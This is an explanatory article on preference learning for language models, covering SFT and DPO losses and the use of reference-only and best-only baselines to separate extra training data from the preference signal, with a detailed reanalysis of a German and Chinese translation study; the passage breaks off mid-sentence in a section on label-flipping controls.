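# Separating extra training data from the preference signal: reference-only and best-only baselines in preference learning

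## What does preference learning add to ordinary fine-tuning?

Reference-only and best-only baselines are control conditions in experiments on preference learning, a stage of language-model training that uses judgments about which of several outputs is better. In both baselines, researchers train the model on one output per prompt and leave out the comparisons. If that model scores as well as one trained with preference learning, the extra text was enough to produce the gain without the comparisons.

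A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not reliably useful. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and continued the sentence in English. Further training, commonly in two parts, corrects this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given outputs without comparing outputs. Preference learning uses outputs that people or programs have ranked, paired or scored, and makes the better ones more probable than the worse ones. It is appealing partly because a person who could not write a good answer can often still tell which of two answers is better.

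### One prompt as three kinds of training example

A reference output, the answer a dataset provides as the correct or human-written one, can be worse than a model's own output. *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (Zhu, Trenous and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from German-to-English translation. The source is a news sentence about a large car-tuning meeting on the evening of Saturday 25 July 2020 in the Südstadt, a southern district of Nuremberg. The reference translation wrongly puts the meeting in "a city south of Nürnberg" and omits the date. One of the translations by the paper's model has "Nuremberg's south district" and keeps the date, and professional translators scored it higher than the reference.

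An invented third candidate gets both the day and the place wrong. On a scale from 1 to 6, the hypothetical scores are 5.4 for the model's good translation, 4.0 for the reference output and 2.6 for the third candidate. The same material can be used in training in several forms.

| Form | What the training example contains | What the loss can use |
|---|---|---|
| SFT example | The prompt and one output, for instance the reference output | The text of that output |
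| Preference pair | The prompt, a chosen output (5.4) and a rejected output (4.0) | Both texts, and which of them is better |
| Scored list | The prompt and all three outputs with their scores | All the texts, their order and the distances between them |

The better output in a pair is called the chosen output, and the worse one is called the rejected output. In this pair, the reference output is the rejected one. Other datasets are built so that the reference output is always the chosen one. For its text-generation task, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) pairs the reference text with a model-written continuation and treats the reference text as better.

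Developers can also convert one form of preference data into another. A ranking of N outputs yields N(N−1)/2 pairs, so three translations give three pairs and five give ten. If an annotator only picks a favourite, N outputs give N−1 pairs. Converting scores into pairs discards the distances between them, so 5.4 against 4.0 and 5.4 against 2.6 both become a win for the higher-scored output.

### The SFT loss

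Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so as to make a quantity called the loss smaller. For SFT the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all the training examples. The parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with those parameters gives to the whole output $y$ after the prompt $x$. That probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

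$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If an output has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the output has probability 0.0625 and the loss is about 2.77. Raising the last token to 0.5 brings the loss down to about 2.08.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as imitation of expert behaviour that depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. For example, SFT on the reference output for the Nuremberg sentence makes "a city south of Nürnberg" more probable, and nothing in the loss marks the phrase as an error. The loss also includes only the reference output $y$. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, raising the probability of $y$ must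 lower that of some others, but the loss does not specify which, so a good paraphrase may lose as much probability as a bad mistranslation.

### From choices to scores

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some link between the quality of two outputs and the choice that a person makes between them. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry for contests of all kinds, sports tournaments included. It supposes that each output has an unobserved score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one output to another is

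$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Under this model, annotators often disagree about two translations with similar rewards and rarely about two with very different rewards. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, and the derivation of the DPO loss relies on this property.

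The Plackett–Luce model extends this to ranked lists by treating a ranking as a sequence of choices, first the best output from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing an output is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Many preference-learning systems first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards outputs with high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), reads a reward off the language model itself:

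$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training begins, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. This reward is positive if training has made the output more probable, negative if it has made the output less probable, and zero if the probability is unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues derived the expression from the optimum of a problem that balances reward against distance from the starting model. The derivation also produces a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt are subtracted.

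Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen output (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected output (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over pairs with their prompts. Each reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio defined above, so the frozen starting model enters the loss twice, once for each output. At the first step the trained model is identical to the frozen one, so both rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every pair.

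What happens next depends on the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise the loss fastest. Training steps the opposite way. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

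The final bracket pushes up the probability of the chosen output and pushes down that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how wrongly the model orders the pair. The weight starts at 0.5, rises to about 0.95 if the rejected output leads by 3 units of reward, and falls to about 0.05 if the chosen output leads by 3, at which point the pair has little effect on the update. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a lead of 3 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 30. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model drift further from its frozen copy before a pair loses its influence.

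SFT on the chosen output has the gradient $-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which also appears in the DPO gradient. A DPO step on one pair is a weighted SFT step towards the chosen output plus an equally weighted step away from the rejected one, so DPO adds the weight and the step away from the rejected output.

DPO pushes up the probability of the chosen output, but that probability can still fall, because the chosen and rejected outputs depend on the same parameters, often share most of their words, and can move together. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO drives only the margin between the two. If the log-probability of the chosen output goes from −20 to −22 while that of the rejected output goes from −21 to −31, the loss falls because the margin has grown by 8, but the model is now about seven times less likely to write the chosen output.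 *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats it as common. DPO is therefore not just SFT on the chosen outputs with an added benefit, since it can train on a chosen output without making it more probable.

### Two meanings of "reference"

The subscript in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stands for "reference", and much of the literature calls the frozen starting model the reference model or reference policy. This model supplies probabilities to the loss and never changes during training. A reference output is a piece of text, such as a professional translation, and the reference-only baseline is named after this second meaning. Rafailov and colleagues use the word both ways in one paper, for the frozen model in their formulas and for the human-written summaries against which they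 compare their system's summaries. In the names of preference-learning methods, "reference-free" normally means that the loss has no frozen starting model, but such a method may well train on reference outputs.

### More data or better information

Preference learning rarely starts from a raw pretrained model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT as typically the first stage of adaptation, followed by training on human preferences. Jiang and colleagues also find that developers usually apply SFT and reinforcement learning one after the other. The obvious test of a preference stage is to score the model before and after it.

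The two models in such a test differ in more than the use of preferences. The later model has also been trained on new prompts and answers, and has gone through more parameter updates. The added data volume depends on what one counts. Three ranked translations of the Nuremberg sentence are one prompt and three outputs, but they make three pairs, and one pass over those pairs processes six outputs' worth of tokens.

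Either the new text or the comparisons could plausibly raise a score. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference optimization on a fixed dataset as mostly reshaping existing behaviour. In its account, the model could usually have produced both the chosen and the rejected outputs already, and training shifts probability between them. A professional translation, however, may contain a term or phrase that the model would hardly ever have written, and the model can learn it by imitation alone. Zhu and colleagues, whose own translation experiment added data in the preference stage, noted that a gain "could be trivial" if it came from showing the model more samples.

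The remedy is to add arms (training conditions) that start from the same SFT model. The reference-only baseline is SFT on the reference outputs for the prompts used in preference learning. The best-only baseline is SFT on the top-rated or chosen output for each of those prompts. For the Nuremberg sentence, the reference-only arm would train on the translation with the misplaced city, and the best-only arm would train on the model's own, more accurate translation. If a dataset always uses the reference output as the chosen one, the two arms are the same.

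Some experiments start from a best-only model. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue experiments, so they fine-tuned a general language model on the chosen outputs and used the result as the frozen starting model for DPO. Comparing results before and after DPO therefore compares DPO with a best-only baseline, although the DPO model has still had more updates.

The reference-only and best-only baselines allow a stricter test of the preference signal, which is the information in the ranking, the scores and the rejected outputs beyond the text of the best output. This test measures the residual gain, which is the score after preference learning minus the score of the strongest matched baseline. Suppose a model scores 60 after its first SFT stage, 63 with reference-only training, 64 with best-only training and 65 with preference learning. Preference learning raises the first-stage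 score by 5 points, but the residual gain is 1 point.

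## How did one translation study test whether its gain was only more data?

Zhu and colleagues compared preference learning with a reference-only baseline (REF) and a best-only baseline (BEST) in a translation experiment, which they presented at the computational-linguistics conference NAACL in June 2024. Their published scores are enough to calculate the residual gain for three language models. An ablation (a set of runs that each leave out part of the method) gives some idea of where that gain comes from.

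### The data and the arms

The experiment covers translation in both directions between English and German and between English and Chinese. The main model is Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model built on LLaMA-1. Zhu and colleagues first trained it with SFT on about 30,000 sentence pairs from the 2017, 2018 and 2019 test sets of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. All the arms start from the resulting model, VicunaMT.

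For the preference stage, Zhu and colleagues built a dataset named MAPLE. Its training set has 4,400 source sentences, 1,100 for each translation direction, from the WMT test sets of 2020 and 2021. Each source comes with the reference translation and four outputs from VicunaMT. One output comes from beam search, which follows several candidate translations at once and returns the most probable one it finds. The other three are random samples. They gave priority to sentences on which the beam-search output had a middling automatic score and the four outputs differed widely, because easy sentences would have produced four good translations and little to compare.

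Two professional translators scored each of the five translations in a set from 1 to 6, in steps of 0.2. They saw all five together, unlabelled and in random order. A score of 4 means the translation keeps the general meaning but is worded mechanically and may contain errors, and a 6 is what a professional would write. MAPLE records the average of the two translators' scores. The reference translations scored highest overall, although the beam-search output scored higher than the reference in 21% of cases.

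REF and BEST each train on one translation per source, while the preference-learning arm uses all five with their scores. Zhu and colleagues report a single learning rate and a single batch size of 96 for both SFT and preference learning. At that batch size, one pass over the sources takes about 46 updates. REF and BEST must differ on at least the 21% of sources where beam search won, but they may share most of the rest, so similar results would not be surprising. Later translation work has kept the best-only arm. *M^2PO* (2025), for example, includes SFT on the top-ranked candidates.

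### The loss

The preference loss is based on the Plackett–Luce model. The reward of an output is its log-probability under the model being trained, so the loss does not use a frozen starting model. Zhu and colleagues were concerned that if two good translations differ only in word order and the translators slightly prefer one, a loss based on rank order alone still lowers the other's probability. They therefore weighted the loss by the differences between scores, as *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had done for dialogue.

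Let $y^1,\dots,y^L$ be the translations of a source $x$ from best to worst, and let $s_i$ be the human score of $y^i$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^i\mid x)^{d_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{L}\pi_\theta(y^j\mid x)^{d_{ij}}}\;-\;\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^1\mid x)\right],$$

$$d_{ij}=s_i-s_j\ \text{ for } j>i,\qquad d_{ii}=\max_{j>i}d_{ij}.$$

The last term is ordinary SFT on the best translation. Its weight $\lambda$ can be zero. (The paper's symbol is $\beta$, which already stands for the DPO setting here.)

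With two translations, the ranking part of the loss reduces to $-\log\sigma(d\,m)$, where $d$ is the difference in score and $m$ is the difference in log-probability. When the model assigns both translations the same probability, the loss pushes them apart with strength $d/2$. This strength is 0.7 for a pair with scores of 5.4 and 4.0, but only 0.1 for a pair with scores of 5.4 and 5.2.

For longer lists, Zhu and colleagues show in an appendix that the weighted formula can break Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds between two options not to depend on the other options available. The weights also change the balance between pushing log-probabilities up and pushing them down, which matters for the ablation. Suppose the three Nuremberg translations have their hypothetical scores of 5.4, 4.0 and 2.6, and each has a log-probability of −20. If every $d$ is 1, the pushes on the three log-probabilities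 are about +0.67, +0.17 and −0.83, which sum to zero. With the score differences included, they are +2.8, −0.7 and −0.7, which sum to +1.4. This net upward push works much like SFT on the best translation, even when $\lambda$ is zero.

### Splitting the gain

The main measure is COMET, a neural network that other researchers trained on human ratings. It scores a translation using the source text and a reference translation, and Zhu and colleagues report the score on a scale from 0 to 100. On the WMT 2022 test set (WMT22), averaged over the four directions, VicunaMT starts at 81.25. REF reaches 82.07, BEST 82.06 and preference learning 83.00.

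Preference learning gains 1.75 points over VicunaMT. Training on the reference outputs alone gains 0.82 points, or 47% of that, leaving a residual gain of 0.93. Comparing only with VicunaMT would have nearly doubled the gain attributed to preferences.

Zhu and colleagues also tested on FLORES-200, a separate multilingual test set, and trained two other models on MAPLE after each had its own SFT stage. In the table, the baseline gain is the increase from the starting score to the higher of the REF and BEST scores.

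| Model and test set | Start | REF | BEST | Preference learning | Baseline gain | Residual gain | Baseline share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VicunaMT, WMT22 | 81.25 | 82.07 | 82.06 | 83.00 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 47% |
| VicunaMT, FLORES-200 | 85.00 | 85.62 | 85.78 | 86.30 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 60% |
| Mistral-Instruct, WMT22 | 81.03 | 81.79 | 81.62 | 82.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 50% |
| Mistral-Instruct, FLORES-200 | 84.78 | 85.37 | 85.34 | 85.67 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 66% |
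| BLOOMZ, WMT22 | 77.57 | 77.53 | 77.72 | 78.42 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 18% |

BLOOMZ has no FLORES-200 row because its developers had already trained it on that material.

The baseline share ranges from 18% to 66%, and much of this spread comes from differences between translation directions. For VicunaMT on FLORES-200, BEST raises the English-to-Chinese score from 80.62 to 84.02, but the other three directions combined show a small decline. LLaMA-1's developers had not deliberately included Chinese in its pretraining text, so extra Chinese sentences probably helped regardless of the training objective. In English-to-German, REF and BEST both fall below the starting score of 86.27, while preference learning reaches 86.73. The low share for BLOOMZ partly reflects changes that offset each other. Both baselines raise its Chinese-to-English score by more than 0.7 and lower its English-to-German score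 by a similar amount.

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that the range of COMET scores differs between translation directions, and that the scale is not guaranteed to be linear. An average can therefore give too much weight to one direction, and a share such as 47% is a rough figure. They suggest also counting how often one system beats another. Preference learning beats the better baseline in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, test set and direction. The exception is Mistral-Instruct from English to German on FLORES-200, where REF leads by 0.06. The 20 results are not independent, since they come from only three preference-trained models.

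*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) helps show whether a reader would notice such differences. It compared automatic scores with human judgements on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by 0.94 on this version of COMET, humans agreed with its ranking about 90% of the time. Agreement was 80% at a difference of 0.56 and 60% at 0.18. VicunaMT's residual gain on WMT22 corresponds to close to 90% agreement, and Mistral-Instruct's on FLORES-200 to between 65% and 70%. Almost none of the systems compared were large language models, so these percentages are only a guide.

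The result is much weaker under BLEU, an older measure that counts word sequences shared with the reference. VicunaMT with preference learning scores 26.81 on WMT22, against 26.58 for REF. On FLORES-200 it scores 30.47, below both BEST (31.05) and the starting model (31.10). Zhu and colleagues consider BLEU the less trustworthy measure, and Kocmi and colleagues' data support them, since even large BLEU differences never reached 90% agreement with humans. Still, whether preference learning improves on the extra data alone on FLORES-200 depends on the metric, and the human evaluation did not cover that test set.

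### What human judges found

On WMT22, translators compared preference learning against VicunaMT and REF, using the same scoring criteria as in MAPLE. Preference learning scored 3.7% to 5.7% higher than VicunaMT and 2.5% to 5.0% higher than REF, depending on the translation direction. The 95% confidence interval was ±1.7 percentage points, so all of these differences are statistically significant.

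The lead in human scores, averaged over the directions, is about 4.9% over VicunaMT and 3.7% over REF, so REF is only about 1.1% above VicunaMT. By these scores, the extra reference data accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain, compared with just under half by COMET. "A quarter" is a loose estimate because each figure is uncertain, but the human scores don't suggest that COMET overestimates the part of the gain that extra data doesn't explain.

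The evaluation has no BEST arm, which matters more than the near-tie between REF and BEST on COMET might suggest. BEST trains on data selected using the translators' scores, and the judges applied the same criteria at test time, so if either baseline scored higher with human judges, it would more likely be BEST. The residual gain is the lead over the stronger baseline, so it can be no larger than the lead over REF.

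### Score distances and rank order

The preference signal in MAPLE has two parts, the order of the translations and the distances between their scores. To separate them, Zhu and colleagues set every $d$ in the loss to 1, which keeps the order and discards the distances. They also removed the SFT term, both alone and together with the distances. They report average COMET scores on WMT22.

| Training condition | VicunaMT | Mistral-Instruct |
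|---|---|---|
| Before the preference stage | 81.25 | 81.03 |
| Full preference loss | 83.00 | 82.56 |
| Without the SFT term | 83.00 | 82.54 |
| Without score distances | 82.22 | 81.92 |
| Without either | 74.65 | 60.70 |
| SFT term only | 82.07 | 81.79 |

For VicunaMT, rank order with the SFT term beats SFT alone by 0.15, and the distances add another 0.78. Removing the distances therefore removes about five-sixths of the residual gain. The split for Mistral-Instruct is nearly the same, at 0.13 and 0.64. On the scale of Kocmi and colleagues, humans would agree with COMET about a difference of 0.15 a little under 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

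Training with neither the distances nor the SFT term lowers VicunaMT's score by 6.6 points and Mistral-Instruct's by more than 20. The loss then depends only on relative probabilities, so the probabilities of all five translations can fall together. For VicunaMT, four of the five are its own outputs. This fall in probability, called likelihood displacement, also occurs in DPO, but this loss lacks the frozen copy that DPO uses to keep the model near its starting point.

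The rank-only score of 82.22 does not show that rankings in general carry little information. Zhu and colleagues found that the rank-only loss needed a larger SFT weight, which brought the training closer to plain SFT, so the score reflects a mixture of the two losses. They did not run DPO, which also learns from rank order alone.

The ablation also does not show that the translators' exact scores produced the 0.78 points. Setting every $d$ to 1 discards the graded scores, but it also removes the surplus upward push on the best translation and changes the strength of the whole loss. The surplus could explain why the SFT term is redundant while the distances are present but essential once they are removed. Replacing the five human scores with evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 could help separate the information in the scores from their mechanical effect on training, because it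 would keep only the rank order while leaving the form of the loss intact.

Song and colleagues ran dialogue experiments with nearly the same loss, but they took distances from a reward model instead of human scores and measured the results with a second reward model. On pairs of responses, the full loss scored 55.35. Removing the distances lowered this only to 55.04, while removing both the distances and the SFT term lowered it to 46.17. When they added a third response written by ChatGPT, removing the distances slightly raised the score, from 67.97 to 68.40, and removing both lowered it to 43.16. In both studies, the score fell sharply without both components, but the distances had a large benefit only in translation. This may be because human scores are more informative than a reward model's, or because the tasks differ, but neither study tested these explanations.

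### Up to 1.4 million more sentence pairs

REF and BEST have the same number of source sentences as MAPLE. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether training on much more ordinary translation data could match preference learning. They combined the WMT test sets of 2020 and 2021 with News Commentary, a collection of translated news articles, to get 1.4 million sentence pairs, about 320 times the number of sources in MAPLE. They ran SFT on different fractions of this data, starting from VicunaMT and from Mistral-Instruct after its SFT stage. More data did not always help, and neither model reached the score it had achieved with preference learning on 4,400 sources.

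This is good evidence against the idea that the preference arm won because 4,400 reference translations were too few. It is weaker evidence about the value of preferences, because earlier work had found that language models gain little from large amounts of such data. *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023) showed that they need less of it than traditional translation models do. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters translated best after SFT on 10,000 sentence pairs, with a BLEU score of 43.6, which fell to 42.5 with 100,000 pairs and 40.0 with 10 million. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that going from 1,024 to about 75,000 examples raised COMET by only 0.5 points on average.

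REF gained more than that, 0.82 points, from only 4,400 examples, even though VicunaMT had already trained on 30,000. The two experiments used different models and translation directions, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But MAPLE's reference translations may have been unusually useful because its source sentences were chosen for their difficulty. If so, the 1.4 million pairs differ from MAPLE in the kind of source sentence as well as in number, and REF is the better-matched control even though it is far smaller.

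*Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that more fine-tuning data improved translation at every model size it tested, with the largest gains between small and moderate amounts, so the plateau is not general. Zhu and colleagues' result holds for their two models, four translation directions and particular mixture of text. Their test also added only reference translations, so it does not show how well a best-only arm would do with more sources and top-rated translations for each.

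### One output against five

Preference learning also trains on more text than the baselines do. REF and BEST each use 4,400 translations, while the preference arm uses 22,000 from the same number of source sentences. Some of the remaining gain could therefore come from the additional translations. One way to check would be to add an SFT arm trained on all five translations of each sentence (the next section compares such controls), but the study did not include one.

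Some of the study's other results make this explanation less likely. The additional translations are mostly VicunaMT's own earlier outputs, so imitating them should teach it little. For Mistral-Instruct and BLOOMZ, the same translations come from a different model and might contain something new. If new text caused the residual gain, that gain should be larger for these two models. On WMT22 it is smaller, at 0.77 for Mistral-Instruct and 0.70 for BLOOMZ, compared with 0.93 for VicunaMT.

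Zhu and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating preference learning with only two, three or four translations per source. One version used the highest-ranked translations, while the other used the best one and filled the rest from the bottom of the ranking. The version with the worst translations did better at every size, and its advantage was larger when there were few translations, such as two per source. Both versions trained on the same number of outputs, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Bad translations are also poor examples to imitate, which suggests that the model benefited from the contrast. Using all five translations gave the best results, but that changes both the amount of text and the range of quality.

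### Tuning and repeated runs

According to the appendix, Zhu and colleagues used validation loss to choose the SFT weight in the preference loss from 0, 0.05 and 0.1. Preference learning therefore had up to three tries, and they report no similar search for REF or BEST. This choice made little difference, since removing the SFT term changed the scores by at most 0.02. The shared learning rate is a more serious concern. A rate that suits the preference loss may not suit SFT on 4,400 sentences, and a poorly tuned baseline would make the residual gain look larger than it is.

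One row of the ablation also seems inconsistent with the loss. The SFT term uses the best translation, so "SFT term only" should match BEST, which scored 82.06 for VicunaMT and 81.62 for Mistral-Instruct. Its scores are instead 82.07 and 81.79, identical to those of REF. Either the table reuses the REF results or the SFT term used reference outputs in practice. The discrepancy is 0.01 points for VicunaMT and 0.17 for Mistral-Instruct, and the latter is larger than the 0.13 points that rank order seems to add in the ablation.

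Zhu and colleagues report a single score for each arm and no repeated runs with different random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and other chance elements. It is therefore unknown how much the COMET score would change if they trained the same arm again. The confidence interval in the human evaluation does not measure this, because it describes variation among the judgements of one trained model. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole residual gain, given the consistent lead over both baselines in three models, but the 0.15 points for rank order could easily be noise.

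## Which baseline rules out which explanation?

If Zhu and colleagues had added an SFT arm with all five translations of each sentence, it would have matched preference learning in the amount of text but also taught the model to imitate the bad translations. No control arm matches preference learning in everything except the preferences, so the right arm depends on which explanation a researcher wants to test.

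### What changes besides the preferences

A preference stage can change at least eleven things at once, four of which concern the training material. The model trains on new prompts and new outputs, which may come from a different subject domain, and a stronger writer may have produced the outputs. For example, a model that trains on more news before being tested on news may improve without learning anything from comparisons.

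The number of outputs per prompt, the number of tokens and the number of parameter updates can also change. Three more changes depend on judgements of quality: someone selects the better outputs, the model also trains on rejected ones, and the loss uses the order or scores of the outputs. Selection is a borderline case because finding the best output takes a judgement, but afterwards only the text of that output remains. The eleventh change is tuning effort, since researchers may try many settings for their new loss and only one for the baseline.

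The table lists control arms that hold some of these things constant. All the arms start from the same SFT model.

| Arm | Same as in preference learning | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| Continued SFT on the old data | Number of updates, if researchers match it | All the new material and all the judgements |
| Reference-only | Prompts and domain | Often the writer; the number of outputs; all the judgements |
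| SFT on one randomly picked output per prompt | Prompts, domain and writers | Number of outputs; all the judgements |
| Best-only | Prompts, domain and selection by quality | Number of outputs; rejected outputs; order and scores |
| SFT on all outputs | Prompts and every output | Selection, order and scores; the model imitates bad outputs too |
| Larger SFT set | Tokens or updates, which can also be higher | Prompts, often domain and writer; all the judgements |
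| Preference learning with shuffled labels | Prompts, outputs, loss, tokens and updates | Labels mark a random output as better |
| Preference learning with reversed labels | The same | Labels mark the worse output as better |
| Preference learning with tied labels | The same | Labels mark no output as better |

### One output per prompt

Continued SFT on the old data tests whether the first SFT stage stopped too early. If preference learning beats this baseline, extra updates alone cannot explain the gain, but the new material still could. If the two score the same, the new material and the preferences together added nothing detectable.

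Training on a randomly picked output adds new prompts and outputs without selecting for quality. If preference learning scores no higher than this arm, neither selection nor comparison has helped. If it scores higher, either could be the cause, and a best-only arm can help separate them. The difference between the best-only and random-pick scores measures the value of selection, since both arms train on one output per prompt from the same pool.

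The choice of answer pool matters too. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) studies GRAPE, an SFT method that picks the answer with the highest probability under the starting model. One control instead picked a random answer for each of 350,400 prompts, from a pool that combined the answers in an existing SFT dataset with winning answers from preference datasets. Training on these random picks gave average scores 2.3 to 3.2 points higher than training on the original SFT answers, depending on the starting model. A preference method that drew on this pool could show a similar gain over the original answers without using any comparisons, because the text is better to train on.

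If preference learning beats the reference-only arm, training on new prompts with one supplied answer each does not explain the whole gain. But the references may be poor, as some in MAPLE were. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023) notes that reference summaries often come from web documents and may be neither very good nor in the style readers prefer.

A good reference can also be a poor training example if its writer differs too much from the model. In a separate experiment on code, maths and logic, Zhang and colleagues found that four models scored 2.7 to 13.8 points higher when trained on GRAPE's picks than when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model they used. Preference learning on a model's own samples could therefore beat a reference-only arm partly because the samples suit the model better.

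A best-only arm reduces this problem when the top-rated outputs come from the same source as the rejected ones, but a model's own best samples may contain little that is new to it. Researchers need both arms, because with only a best-only arm they could miss a large gain available from the references, and with only a reference-only arm they could mistake the effects of bad references for the effects of lacking preferences.

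If preference learning does not beat best-only, the rejected outputs and the order of the remaining outputs have added nothing detectable. The judgements may still have been valuable, because they were needed to find the best outputs. Picking the best of five outputs settles four of the ten pairwise comparisons. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT with the negative examples removed as a form of reward-weighted SFT. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that when rewards are sparse, SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. Best-only is therefore partly a preference method, and beating it is a stricter test than beating SFT on unselected text.

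Two best-only arms can also differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues began with a summarisation model whose summaries beat the references 45.0% of the time, according to a ranking model. SFT on the chosen summaries from a human-feedback dataset, all written by other models, raised this to 51.7%. SFT on the best of eight summaries from the model itself raised it to 65.4%, though this figure is probably somewhat too high because the same ranking model both selected the summaries and scored the results. Their preference method reached 86.2%, so its residual gain is about 35 points over the first best-only arm and 21 over the second.

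### More outputs or more prompts

SFT on all outputs tests whether the model benefits from the extra text alone. If preference learning only matches this baseline, the extra text is enough to explain the gain. If preference learning does better, the result may be less impressive than it looks, because SFT raises the probability of the worst output as directly as that of the best. With the three hypothetical scores for the Nuremberg translations, 5.4, 4.0 and 2.6, a model that reproduced all three equally often would average 4.0, well below the best.

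A random pick also gives every output the same weight on average, so comparing it with SFT on all outputs isolates the benefit of seeing several outputs per prompt. In the experiment with 350,400 prompts, Zhang and colleagues also trained on all 1.03 million answers in the pool, about three per prompt. Compared with the random pick, this scored 1.4 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.8 higher for Mistral-7B, but 1.3 lower for Qwen2.5-7B. Each arm made one pass over its data, so the arm with all the answers also had about three times as much training.

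A larger SFT set tests whether enough ordinary data could produce equally good results. The code, maths and logic experiment is a precedent. Its original dataset had about 80,800 prompts and more than 280,000 answers. One arm used three times as many answers per prompt, which Zhang and colleagues drew at random from a pool they had checked for correctness. GRAPE used the original number of answers.

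| Model | Original data | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

The enlarged arm did not improve the average score of any model, and GRAPE outperformed it with a smaller dataset. GRAPE does not train on comparisons, so this result is about the choice of SFT data, but it shows how an enlarged arm can rule out a simple explanation based on data volume.

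More data may still help, despite this result. For Qwen2.5-7B, the enlarged set raised all three coding scores but lowered four of the six maths scores, one of them from 59.5 to 22.8. Such a large fall in one kind of task suggests a problem with the mixture of answers or the training settings. All the arms used the same learning rate and one pass over the data, and settings that suit the original dataset may not suit one three times as large. If a preference method beats SFT on a larger set, that shows only that it beats SFT on that particular set with those settings.

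### Changing only the labels

Researchers can also keep the preference loss and all the text, and change only which output counts as better. With DPO, the effect depends on how many labels they flip. Let $m$ be the reward of the truly better output minus that of the worse one, and let $p$ be the probability that the label is wrong. The expected loss and its slope are

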